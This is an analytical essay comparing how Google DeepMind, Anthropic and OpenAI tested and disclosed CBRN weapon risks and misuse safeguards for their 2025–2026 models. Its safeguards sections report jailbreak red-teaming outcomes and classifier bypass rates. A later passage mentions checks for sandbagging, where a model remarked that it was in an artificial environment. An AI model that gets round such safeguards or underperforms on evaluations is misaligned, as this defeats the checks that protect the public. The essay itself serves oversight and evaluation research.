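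Anthropic divided its account among three documents. Its *System Card* (2025) gives the test results for Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that Anthropic's safeguards against misuse are sufficient, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the company's decision to activate those protections and its protection against theft. OpenAI described its tests and safeguards in one document, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

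### Three thresholds and the same doubt

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matches capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASL). A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education to acquire, make or use CBRN weapons. Under OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. Google's CBRN Uplift Level 1 concerns models that could help low-resourced actors to cause mass casualty events.

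All three levels are about amateurs more than state programmes, but a model could reach one without reaching the others. A chemistry graduate with a rich backer would fit Anthropic's description but is not low-resourced. Anthropic also compares an attacker who has the model with one who has the tools of 2023, when capable chatbots were already on sale, whereas Google's baseline is no generative AI, which makes its level easier to reach on this point.

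Anthropic's policy requires it to apply the higher protections if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Google had no such requirement in its framework when Deep Think reached the framework's alert threshold.

Anthropic had also decided early, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It explains that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold. This may be why three companies reached the same kind of inconclusive finding within ten weeks.

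OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could carry a model over the High threshold without any one of them looking important. ChatGPT agent was only slightly ahead of earlier models, which were already "on the cusp" of High. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same precautionary classification in almost identical words.

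*ChatGPT Agent*, an online review of OpenAI's evidence, described the company's safeguards as "load-bearing" for the first time, because OpenAI was now relying on them to call a system safe. Anthropic did the same with Opus 4, and Google with Deep Think. Readers of a safety document can learn from capability tests why a company is worried, but they now also need evidence about the safeguards to judge whether the launch was reasonable.

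### The documents side by side

| | Google DeepMind: Deep Think | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1 August 2025, at release | May 2025, at release | 17 July 2025, at release |
| Length | 20 pages, about 5 on CBRN | About 120 pages, 16 on CBRN tests, plus two ASL-3 reports of about 25 pages each | One long web page without page numbers |
| Threshold decision | "cannot rule out" the CCL | "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | No "definitive evidence", but High as a precaution |
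| Capability results | Multiple-choice scores in a chart; survey of 15 experts without figures | Attack plans scored 63% with the model and 25% without it | 4 of 10 very hard biology questions right, against 1.5 for the earlier o3 model |
| Human baselines | None | Control group, and human scores on three tests | Human scores on three tests |
| Named outside partners in testing | None, apart from makers of public benchmarks | Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science, Faculty, three government bodies | SecureBio, Signature Science, Gryphon Scientific |
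| Safeguard performance | No figures | Blocked 99.7% of a set of known jailbreaks | Final monitor caught 83.8% of a set of difficult cases |
| Red-team effort | No figures | Over 3,000 hours on an early version; bounties of up to $26,000 | Red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs; bounty programme for universal jailbreaks |
| Security | In line with RAND level 2 | More than 100 new controls, several of them described | Extra controls against theft of a version without refusals |
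| Argument that the safeguards suffice | Internal safety case | Published with redactions | Published as a summary of an internal report |

### Length and information

Willison (2025), in *System Card*, put the first edition of Anthropic's document at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the one for its previous model. That is six times as long as the Deep Think card, but most of it is not about weapons. Anthropic spends about 30 pages on whether its models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, and 22 on the possible welfare of Claude Opus 4. Its CBRN tests cover two models in 16 pages, many of them with large charts. Google spends about five pages on CBRN for one model, including the safeguards.

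Anthropic and Google also rely on other documents more than OpenAI does. Anthropic keeps most of its information about the ASL-3 safeguards in the two separate reports, so anyone who reads only its system card will miss much of the case for the launch. Google refers readers to its framework for the policy, to Shah and colleagues for the principles behind the safeguards, to research papers for several tests, and to the technical report for the rest of the model family.

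The references in Google's Deep Think model card mostly lead to definitions and methods. None gives the experts' estimates or measures how well the model's safeguards work. The technical report predates the Deep Think launch and covers the generally available Gemini 2.5 models. Shah and colleagues describe safeguards that a developer might use but give no results for Deep Think.

Including them wouldn't have made Google's card much longer. Anthropic's main trial result consists of two averages, a ratio and two thresholds. OpenAI's results for its automated filters fit in a two-row table.

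Extra pages can also add very little. Anthropic devotes a page to a virology test on which all its recent models beat the human experts, and concedes that the test is saturated. OpenAI publishes a table of general safety scores in which ChatGPT agent gets a perfect 1.000 in six of eight categories, and warns that the test no longer gives a useful signal.

### Anthropic's uplift trial

The most useful capability result in any of these documents comes from a controlled trial by Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without the model and 63% with it, which Anthropic calculates as a 2.53-fold uplift. The uplift for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70-fold.

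Anthropic also published its thresholds. It considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable and an uplift of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic declined to clear it because the result was too close to the limit. The model's results were more concerning on two long virology tasks, where a score above 80% counted in favour of requiring ASL-3 and a score below 50% counted against. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. The published results show that the evidence was mixed and that Anthropic interpreted it cautiously. Google was similarly cautious with Deep Think, but people outside the company cannot tell how close its decision was.

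The trial is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. Anthropic gives both averages a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 times (76% against 12%). Those extremes are unlikely, but the groups are too small to show whether the true uplift is above or below 2.8 times. Writing a plan is also much easier than making a weapon. Every participant made critical errors, and Anthropic calls such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks.

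Even so, comparing people with and without the model measures uplift far more directly than a quiz does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven AI companies, has an entry for Anthropic and "None" for the other six, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google surveyed 15 experts on a closely related question, but this produced estimates, not trial results.

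### Scores with and without human baselines

Google and Anthropic both used three question sets from the LAB-Bench biology benchmark: ProtocolQA, SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 reached or exceeded the human score on all three. Google's chart of Deep Think's scores leaves out the human scores, even though LAB-Bench provides them. Adding them would have taken one line per question set and shown readers whether the model was still below human level.

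OpenAI made one of these sets harder by rewriting 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model had to write a short answer instead of picking one from a list. It also gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs. ChatGPT agent scored higher than the other models in the comparison but below the scientists' median of 42%. This was a different model from Anthropic's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a model can look more expert on multiple-choice questions than when it has to write the answer. If so, Google's multiple-choice scores may overstate Deep Think's practical skill, and a human baseline alone wouldn't fully correct for that.

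The question format matters in virology too. All three companies used questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Experts averaged 22.1% on Anthropic's version, where an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no false ones. The human average on OpenAI's version was 40%. Neither average can serve as a baseline for Google's single-choice version.

OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They saw the greatest potential for uplift among graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, while people with less experience would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

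Deloitte's specialists, who spent three days with Claude, found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain steps toward a weapon but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Google reported very similar findings about Deep Think. The companies' models seem to have had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave readers more of the evidence behind their descriptions.

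Unlike Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also made clear which versions of their models they tested. In many of their tests, both used "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic also tested the ordinary versions and used the highest score from any version in its internal assessment. Testing this way makes it less likely that a tester mistook a refusal for ignorance.

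OpenAI disclosed a flaw in the outside testing of ChatGPT agent that makes part of its own evidence less reliable. The system apparently changed during SecureBio's testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of searches. Its scores on the affected tests fell below those of the older o3 model.

### Error rates for the safeguards

Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Shortly before launch, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques to make about 10,000 test examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had drawn detailed answers from an early version, while an older system blocked 93.1%.

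They also blocked 72.3% of the questions in SecureBio's virology test. Anthropic presents this as a measure of coverage, but it is also a rough indication of how much legitimate research they could obstruct, because virologists are likely to ask similar questions in their work. Anthropic lets organisations apply for an exemption after vetting. OpenAI was building a similar programme for trusted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

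In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, which took them an average of 50 hours. In an earlier exercise, invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to most of the questions.

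Anthropic's own caveats weaken this evidence considerably. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had a lower target for false alarms, so they may have been easier to bypass. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the deployed classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. The public challenge tested resistance to questions about chemical weapons.

Another experiment measured how much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker. Anthropic divided 24 people with no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Those who used a model without safeguards did significantly better than those with only internet search. Those who used a jailbreak on a safeguarded model did about as well as the internet group, despite having an extra day because of technical problems. With groups this small, the trial could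 easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally poor. The result is still valuable because a block rate doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from the answers that get through.

Anthropic also forecast that a publicly known jailbreak that was both universal and highly effective would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It showed no calculation for this, but the forecast is a specific estimate of how often the main defence might fail. Google published nothing comparable for Deep Think.

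OpenAI runs two automated filters on all ChatGPT agent traffic. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and then a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught 96.0% of biology content and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. About 35% of the reasoning model's flags on that set were wrong. With training alone, ChatGPT agent gave safe answers to 87.9% of the hardest prompts from expert red-teamers.

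These figures allow a rough estimate for the whole system. If the layers failed independently and the test sets were comparable, a dangerous answer would get past every layer on 0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838), or about 2.4%, of the hardest prompts. If the filters missed every dangerous answer that training had failed to prevent, the share would be 12.1%. Neither number is a measured failure rate, and the test sets differ, but Google's card doesn't give readers the figures to make even this rough estimate.

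OpenAI states that with the safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm" through the pathways in its threat model. That claim is much stronger than a filter with an 83.8% catch rate can justify, even allowing for the difficulty of the test. As a fallback, OpenAI plans to detect and ban persistent users before they do severe harm. Anthropic's claim is easier to defend because Anthropic promises only significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm and states that its standard doesn't require 100% effectiveness.

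### An attacker who needs only two days

All three companies assume that an attacker would need to use the model many times. Anthropic expects dozens of queries over weeks or months, and OpenAI expects weeks or months of persistent probing. Google DeepMind argues that repeated use gives it repeated chances to catch an attacker. A long project also gives a company time to fix a jailbreak before it does much damage.

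Anthropic also published the objection that a user might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out over several months without asking anything else. Anthropic considers this less likely than sustained use and leaves it out of its main analysis, but admits that its protection is weaker against attackers who need little guidance.

Anthropic's own uplift trial partly supports the objection, because the people who used Opus 4 wrote much better plans within two days. But they also made critical errors, which weakens the objection, because someone who had to correct them would probably need to return to the model. Google's argument for Deep Think is open to the same objection, which Google doesn't discuss in the card.

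### Protection against theft

Anthropic is the most specific of the three about security. It describes several of its more than 100 new controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are very large files, the limit would make them slow to copy out and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing a theft. Any employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and approval from a second person. Anthropic reports that 5.2% of its employees work in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range it had expected to need.

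It also lists attackers it does not claim to stop, including state hackers who target the company specifically and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Google says only that its measures match RAND level 2, so readers have to consult RAND's report to find out which attackers those measures are meant to stop.

OpenAI said less than Google about the security standard it had met. Google committed itself to a named level on an outside organisation's scale. The *ChatGPT Agent* review notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it had implemented the security controls that its policy requires for a High model. The reviewer adds that the requirement is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

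### Where Google disclosed more, and what its rivals kept back

Google DeepMind's capability testing covered more kinds of weapon than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Its open-ended questions included radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic ran no internal tests on those topics and left them to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company. Anthropic doesn't publish those results. OpenAI's decision on the High capability level covered biology and chemistry, and it tested mainly biology.

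Google gave readers more information than Anthropic did even on chemistry, where Google's evidence was thin. Anthropic had no internal chemistry tests at the time and relied on work by the UK and US government AI institutes.

Google was also clearer than OpenAI about which evidence was decisive. It named its expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the Deep Think alert. OpenAI referred to an "incremental improvement" over earlier models but didn't identify a decisive result. ChatGPT agent did no better than those models on the virology test, and SecureBio found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that didn't depend on searching many sources. SecureBio saw the clearest gains in finding and combining obscure information, so this skill may have been the deciding factor.

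Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld a good deal. Anthropic left out some of its CBRN thresholds and results, the details of its threat models, and how its safeguards work on other companies' platforms. It also didn't say how many jailbreaks its final round of testing found, only that there were "several" methods and that it had effective fixes. OpenAI published a summary of its internal safeguards report, omitting whatever it judged useful to attackers. Like Google, both companies had good reason to keep their threat models secret, but they still published overall error rates.

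Anthropic can't make all of its CBRN assessment public, but it shares the complete version with its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment evaluation partners, so at least some people outside the company can compare the published version with the full one. Google doesn't say in the Deep Think card whether its outside testers saw Google's own results or its safety case.

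## What outside readers expected and how they judged the cards

Several researchers outside the companies read these documents closely in 2025. Some complained that Google left out basic details. Others thought its evidence did not support its conclusions, or that nobody independent had checked the evidence. A longer card could supply the missing details, but it would not strengthen a weak test, and readers would still have to trust the company that wrote it.

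### A checklist for reporting the tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a detailed reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests. They published it in August 2025, after taking comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What a company should report, for example |
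|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker it has in mind, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction | Number of questions, their format, how graders worked and how often they agreed |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompting methods |
| Performance | Average scores, uncertainty, number of runs |
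| Baseline | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, disagreements, time allowed for interpretation before release |

For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample passage that shows how specific they want companies to be. In one, an imaginary company describes its attackers as a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Google's definition of a "low-resourced actor" has no such detail. In another, the company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher score would be minor evidence for it and lead to more tests. Google interprets low and high scores the same way but gives no number.

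The standard lets a company black out the name of a pathogen in its sample question. A company can also show sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it without losing credit. Google could have done this for its secret threat models, but the Deep Think card has no such statement.

### How the Gemini cards score

Three of the people who wrote STREAM applied it to the spring 2025 reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They scored each chemical or biological benchmark separately. Even with partial credit, the Gemini card met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any test. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23, and the o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The totals vary because some criteria apply only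 to certain tests, such as those with human graders.

The scorers chose companies that had published enough to compare, so Google's low score does not put it last in the industry. The scores also involve judgement. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, but because time was short, only one made the first assessment of the Gemini card. All three scorers then discussed it. They sent their draft to each company's safety team and considered any objections, so Google's staff had a chance to correct mistakes.

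STREAM gives no credit for information in other documents. Counting Google's technical report would probably have made little difference, because it largely repeated the card's CBRN section.

Google did better than both rivals by giving labelled confidence intervals for its virology score, but its omission of human scores mattered more. When the scorers added those scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of the six sets of questions and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's own chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had roughly caught up with experts.

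The virology comparison overstates the model's performance relative to human experts, because the experts took a harder version of the test. The easier version can also hide progress between models. In OpenAI's tests, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on it, but when the test's makers gave them the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google found an improvement on the easier version, but the chart may understate its size.

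The published scoring does not cover Deep Think. In the table below, "published" marks a finding from that scoring, and every other entry is an informal reading of the cards:

| STREAM criterion | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and threat | Low-resourced actor, not defined further | Same actor; details withheld, no outside statement |
| Scores that rule a capability in or out | Low scores lower concern; no figures | Same |
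| Sample question | None (published) | None |
| Model version and safeguards | March version; no mention of refusal training | Preliminary version, new safeguards off; no mention of refusal training |
| Human scores | None (published) | None |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Not stated (published) | Not stated |

None of the three companies gave a sample question or specified what would have changed its conclusion, so these gaps are not unique to Google. Deep Think's card partly meets another criterion because Google disclosed a disagreement among its experts.

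Most of the gaps would be easy to fill. McCaslin and colleagues found that a company could meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences each, and they provide a three-page template. But the first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, and the alert for Deep Think came mainly from a survey of 15 experts, so Google could have followed STREAM fully without publishing any of the experts' estimates.

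### What two catalogues recorded

The Future of Life Institute made a simpler comparison in an indicator sheet of July 2025, which lists the dangerous-capability tests that seven companies had reported. For chemical and biological risks, it recorded a "high" level of detail for Claude Opus 4 and a "moderate" level for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Meta's Llama 4 had "minimal" detail, and the other three companies had reported no such tests. The sheet also counts pages:

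| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the card | 122 | 17 | 31.5 |
| Pages on severe risks | 36 | 8 | 16 |
| Pages on external evaluations | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |

The cards for Opus 4 and o3 each also cover a second model. Google devoted almost half of its card to severe risks, a larger share than Anthropic did, so its card is short partly because it says little about other subjects.

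In the same sheet, Google's level of detail is "moderate" for CBRN but "high" for the other three areas, cyberattacks, AI research and deception. This suggests Google was willing to report dangerous-capability tests in detail but was more guarded about weapons. That caution is reasonable for attack scenarios but doesn't explain the missing human scores.

The sheet measures how much a company reported, not how good its tests were, and even that measure isn't fully reliable. It lists human baselines among Google's CBRN results, apparently by mistake, since the STREAM scorers found none.

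The *Gemini* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, records what Google disclosed about the Gemini app. It lists the CBRN benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, quotes Google's sentence about bottlenecks and reports Google's conclusion that the model had not reached the CCL. It doesn't assess whether the tests justify that conclusion. On outside testing, it notes only that external raters help to red-team the app and that Google doesn't name them.

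The entry gives no CBRN result for Deep Think, even though subscribers used that model through the same app. Someone relying on it would learn that Google had cleared one model, but not that a stronger one had triggered the CBRN alert.

### How the alert became a "critical threshold"

The Decoder confused the alert threshold with the critical capability level (CCL) only in the body of its launch report on Deep Think. The headline correctly referred to "early warning risks", and the report described the cyber alert accurately, so The Decoder evidently knew that Google had an early-warning mark. Its phrase "critical threshold" mixes "critical capability level" and "alert threshold", an easy mistake with such similar terms.

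The card already contained the correct information, so a longer card would not have prevented this mistake. Google could have helped by repeating, wherever it gave the result, that the model had reached the alert threshold and that Google did not yet know whether it had reached the CCL. Accurate coverage also matters for future disclosure, because a company has less reason to publish an early warning if people will read it as an admission of danger.

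### Does the evidence support the verdict?

Zach Stein-Perlman's June review, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examines how companies draw conclusions from test results. He could not tell whether Google thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. These positions need different evidence. The human scores that the STREAM scorers later added make it hard to argue from the multiple-choice tests that the model was weaker than an expert. To argue that it was safe anyway, Google had to rely on its claim about bottlenecks.

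Stein-Perlman also thinks that companies often fail to get the best performance out of their models during testing. The method can make a large difference. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on a set of AI research tasks, but the score rose to about 0.72 when Google recalculated it to allow several attempts at each task. This was not a CBRN test, though, and answers to multiple-choice questions may depend less on extra attempts.

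A commenter on the review defended the companies' high bar for calling a model dangerous. The tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or keep learning as it works, and the commenter thought this explained much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. The argument is reasonable, and it could explain how a model might match experts on a quiz and still be of limited help to an attacker. But Google didn't make it in the card, and Stein-Perlman's main request was that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy".

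Epoch AI's reviewers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had doubts about the tests themselves. They considered the virology test much more informative about biological weapons than the other five sets of questions in Google's chart, because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. ProtocolQA tests whether models can find errors planted in public laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought many of the WMDP questions resembled a science quiz.

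Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk regard hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment as the main obstacles, and written tests barely measure either. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, and note that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Trials in a real laboratory would provide better evidence, but they are expensive, so the reviewers suggest running them perhaps every six months rather than for every release.

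Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but didn't rule it out either. They therefore thought that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions with Opus 4. The same reasoning suggests that "cannot rule out" might have described Gemini 2.5 Pro better than "CCL not reached", at least on the published evidence.

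In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 about as likely as Opus 4 to cross Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for CBRN weapons, and considered their safeguards much worse. He guessed that without any safeguards, the models of the time would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year. This is one person's guess, and an expected figure can come mostly from a small chance of a very large disaster, so it is better evidence of how seriously some informed readers took the risk than of its actual size.

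Google's verdict on Deep Think is less open to this criticism, because "more evaluation needed" is a much weaker claim than "CCL not reached". Its claim that the new safeguards addressed the risks is the weak point. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, wrote that Google had given "almost no information about its safeguards". He believed Google used classifiers to block dangerous answers, but complained that it hadn't even said so. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though not a complete and valid safety case.

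He also criticized Google's protection against theft, for a different reason. He found it "totally credible" that Google had reached RAND level 2, but considered level 3 appropriate because criminals might steal the weights and publish or sell them. More disclosure would not settle this disagreement about how much security such a model needs. He did not regard Deep Think as an emergency. He thinks misuse through a company's own service is a fairly small problem compared with theft and with AI systems that pursue goals of their own. He examined the safeguards mainly to see whether companies were honest, open and on course to handle more dangerous models.

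### Who checks the company?

Epoch AI's reviewers concluded that they could do little more than trust the companies' results, even for the companies that had published the most. They pointed to a conflict of interest, since a company that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a release or pay for safeguards, and so has a reason to test too little or understate what it finds. They suggested that readers might put more trust in tests by government institutes or outside organisations such as SecureBio and RAND.

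Ho and Berg found that outside testing organisations published results infrequently, sometimes without naming the models, and often may not have had access to models before release. Companies also rarely ran their models on one another's private tests, so nobody knew how Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial.

Naming an outside tester is not enough. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model, and it proposes a standard format for this information. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gave some of this information, on payment and access, but did not name the groups. The parliamentarians whose letter Nolan covered in August asked for some of the same information. Google's reply to Fortune about the letter did not discuss whether the bottleneck argument was sound.

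Extra detail from Google about its own tests helps only if someone else can check it, because a reader who has only the company's account cannot tell an honest report from a selective one. McCaslin and colleagues give examples from other industries, including Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. None of the reviewers accuses Google of anything similar.

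Under STREAM's provision for sensitive material, an outside body could read Google's threat models, the experts' estimates and the red-teaming results, then publish a short statement on whether this evidence supports the company's conclusion. The statement would add perhaps a paragraph to the card. It would be harder to find a body with enough expertise and access, and to give it time to finish before launch. Even the specialist groups Google chose for Deep Think had not finished by its launch.

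## September 2025 to 2026: separate framework reports from Gemini 3 onward

Google began publishing its severe-risk tests in a separate report alongside the model card in November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, had only a card. The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than ten times as long as the Deep Think card.

| Model | Release | Safety documents | CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Evidence on CBRN safeguards |
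|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 20-page card, same day | Alert threshold reached, CCL not ruled out | No figures |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Card and 25-page framework report, same month | Neither reached | No figures |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 9-page card, same month | Neither reached | No figures |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026, limited access first | 14-page card; 217-page report dated October 2026 | Google "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching the CCL | Sections on coverage and on resistance to jailbreaks |

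Google put an exact date on its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card but only a month on the later reports. Readers therefore can't tell from the later reports how many days after launch Google published them, the kind of delay people argued about in the spring of 2025.

### Version 3.0 of the framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. It redefined CBRN Uplift Level 1 in terms of expected harm and changed when Google has to review a model's safeguards. It requires a governance body to approve the safety case before any external deployment, not only before "general availability". This closes the loophole for "experimental" releases, at least for models that Google judges to have reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

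The promise about testing was looser. Google wrote that it assesses risk "for" a new model's first external deployment, and did not change this to "prior to" until version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026.

Version 3.0 also lists factors that a safety case can take into account, including how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how many people will get the model, and what is already on the market. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to add much risk if a rival already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. A rival's model still doesn't affect whether a Gemini model has reached the CCL, but it can help to justify releasing one that has.

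That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer adopts it, each can cite the others as justification, and the least careful company sets the standard. Google nearly concedes this when it writes that its mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

Models that may or may not have reached a CCL, such as Deep Think, pose a harder problem. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind promises to "mitigate accordingly" for such models, but its label for them, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", does not appear in version 3.0 or 3.1 of the framework. Both versions require a safety case only for models that have reached a CCL. Google prepared one for Deep Think anyway, but the framework does not require it to do the same for similar models in the future.

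Version 3.0 of the framework keeps the old disclosure rule, which doesn't commit Google DeepMind to publishing anything, so the framework doesn't require the separate reports.

### The Gemini 3 Pro report and the Deep Think card

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro covers all the risk domains, with about four pages on CBRN tests. It compares with the August card as follows:

| Item | Deep Think card | Gemini 3 Pro report |
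|---|---|---|
| Verdict | More evaluation needed | CCL not reached |
| Multiple-choice tests | Chart without human scores | Chart without human scores |
| Expert red-teaming | 15 experts, no estimates published | Number of experts not given, no estimates published |
| Chemistry | No open-ended internal test | Included in the expert red-teaming |
| Trial with people | None | Preliminary results of an outside laboratory trial, no figures |
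| Outside testers | Unnamed, interim findings | Unnamed, findings for both pairs of domains |
| Safeguards against misuse | Five, including monitoring and account bans | Filters and training, with no account of monitoring or bans |
| Safety case | Internal, reviewed by a named council | Not mentioned |
| Security | In line with RAND level 2 | A list of general measures, no RAND level |

The verdict is based on a more systematic exercise than the one in August. Experts designed detailed attack scenarios and divided them into stages, each with a short summary of what an attacker could find on the internet alone. They then tried to get better information from the model. Google DeepMind reports "minimal uplift" in all four CBRN domains, mostly as time saved.

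The reasons for the verdict differ by domain. The answers on biological, chemical and radiological weapons lacked detail or correct multi-step instructions. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but Google discounted them because they contained little that was not already on the web.

Novelty is a reasonable test, since the framework is about what the model adds. But a chatbot that collects and organizes public information may also add something, which Google counts as saving time. Whether that is minor depends on how much time it saves, because someone who would abandon a project after a year might finish it if the reading took a month. Google had asked its experts about time savings for Deep Think too, but published no figure in either document.

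The outside testers came to similar conclusions. The chemical and biological testers found that the model could save time for technically trained users but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training. This finding fits a CCL about amateurs better than one about "low to medium resourced" actors, since a well-trained person can have little money. The radiological and nuclear testers rated the model's potential for malign misuse "moderate", the second-lowest level on a four-level scale. Google calls this rating consistent with its own finding of minimal uplift but does not explain what the testers meant by "moderate".

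The most promising addition is a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded it. Novices worked on a biological threat scenario, some with language models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and others with only the internet. Epoch AI's reviewers had asked for this kind of evidence. Google DeepMind cites the preliminary results in support of its verdict but gives no numbers, including the number of participants. The results also concern an older model, so they are better evidence about the general gap between test scores and laboratory work than about Gemini 3 Pro.

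Google ran its full CBRN tests on "a similar earlier version" of the model and only limited extra tests on the final one. It also checked whether the model had done badly on purpose (sandbagging). The automated checks covered every domain, but Google's staff read transcripts by hand only for AI research and misalignment, so CBRN had only the automated check. Staff found no sandbagging in the transcripts they read, though the model did remark in them that it was in an artificial environment.

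The longer report gives less information about safeguards than the Deep Think card does. It doesn't describe how Google monitors use, who reads flagged conversations or when Google closes an account. It says guardrails "may include" query filters and fine-tuning. Its only substantial addition is an explanation of how Google distinguishes forbidden answers from permitted ones. Google blocks a response that helps with an attack "in a concrete way" and allows one that is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. The report illustrates this distinction only with cybersecurity examples.

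The change follows from the verdict, since Google needed the safeguards to justify launching Deep Think but didn't need them to justify launching Gemini 3 Pro. It still deployed them as a precaution, though, and readers had no more evidence that they worked than in August.

### The unnamed testers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents in his newsletter, was disappointed that Google said so little about outside testing. He could not see why it left out the testers' names. He hoped the testers were reputable and perhaps included government institutes, but he could not check this from the documents.

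He proposed that publicly named testers confirm at release that Google had reported the basic facts correctly and that they had found nothing alarming. Their full reports could follow later, which would answer the usual objection that careful outside work takes longer than a launch schedule allows.

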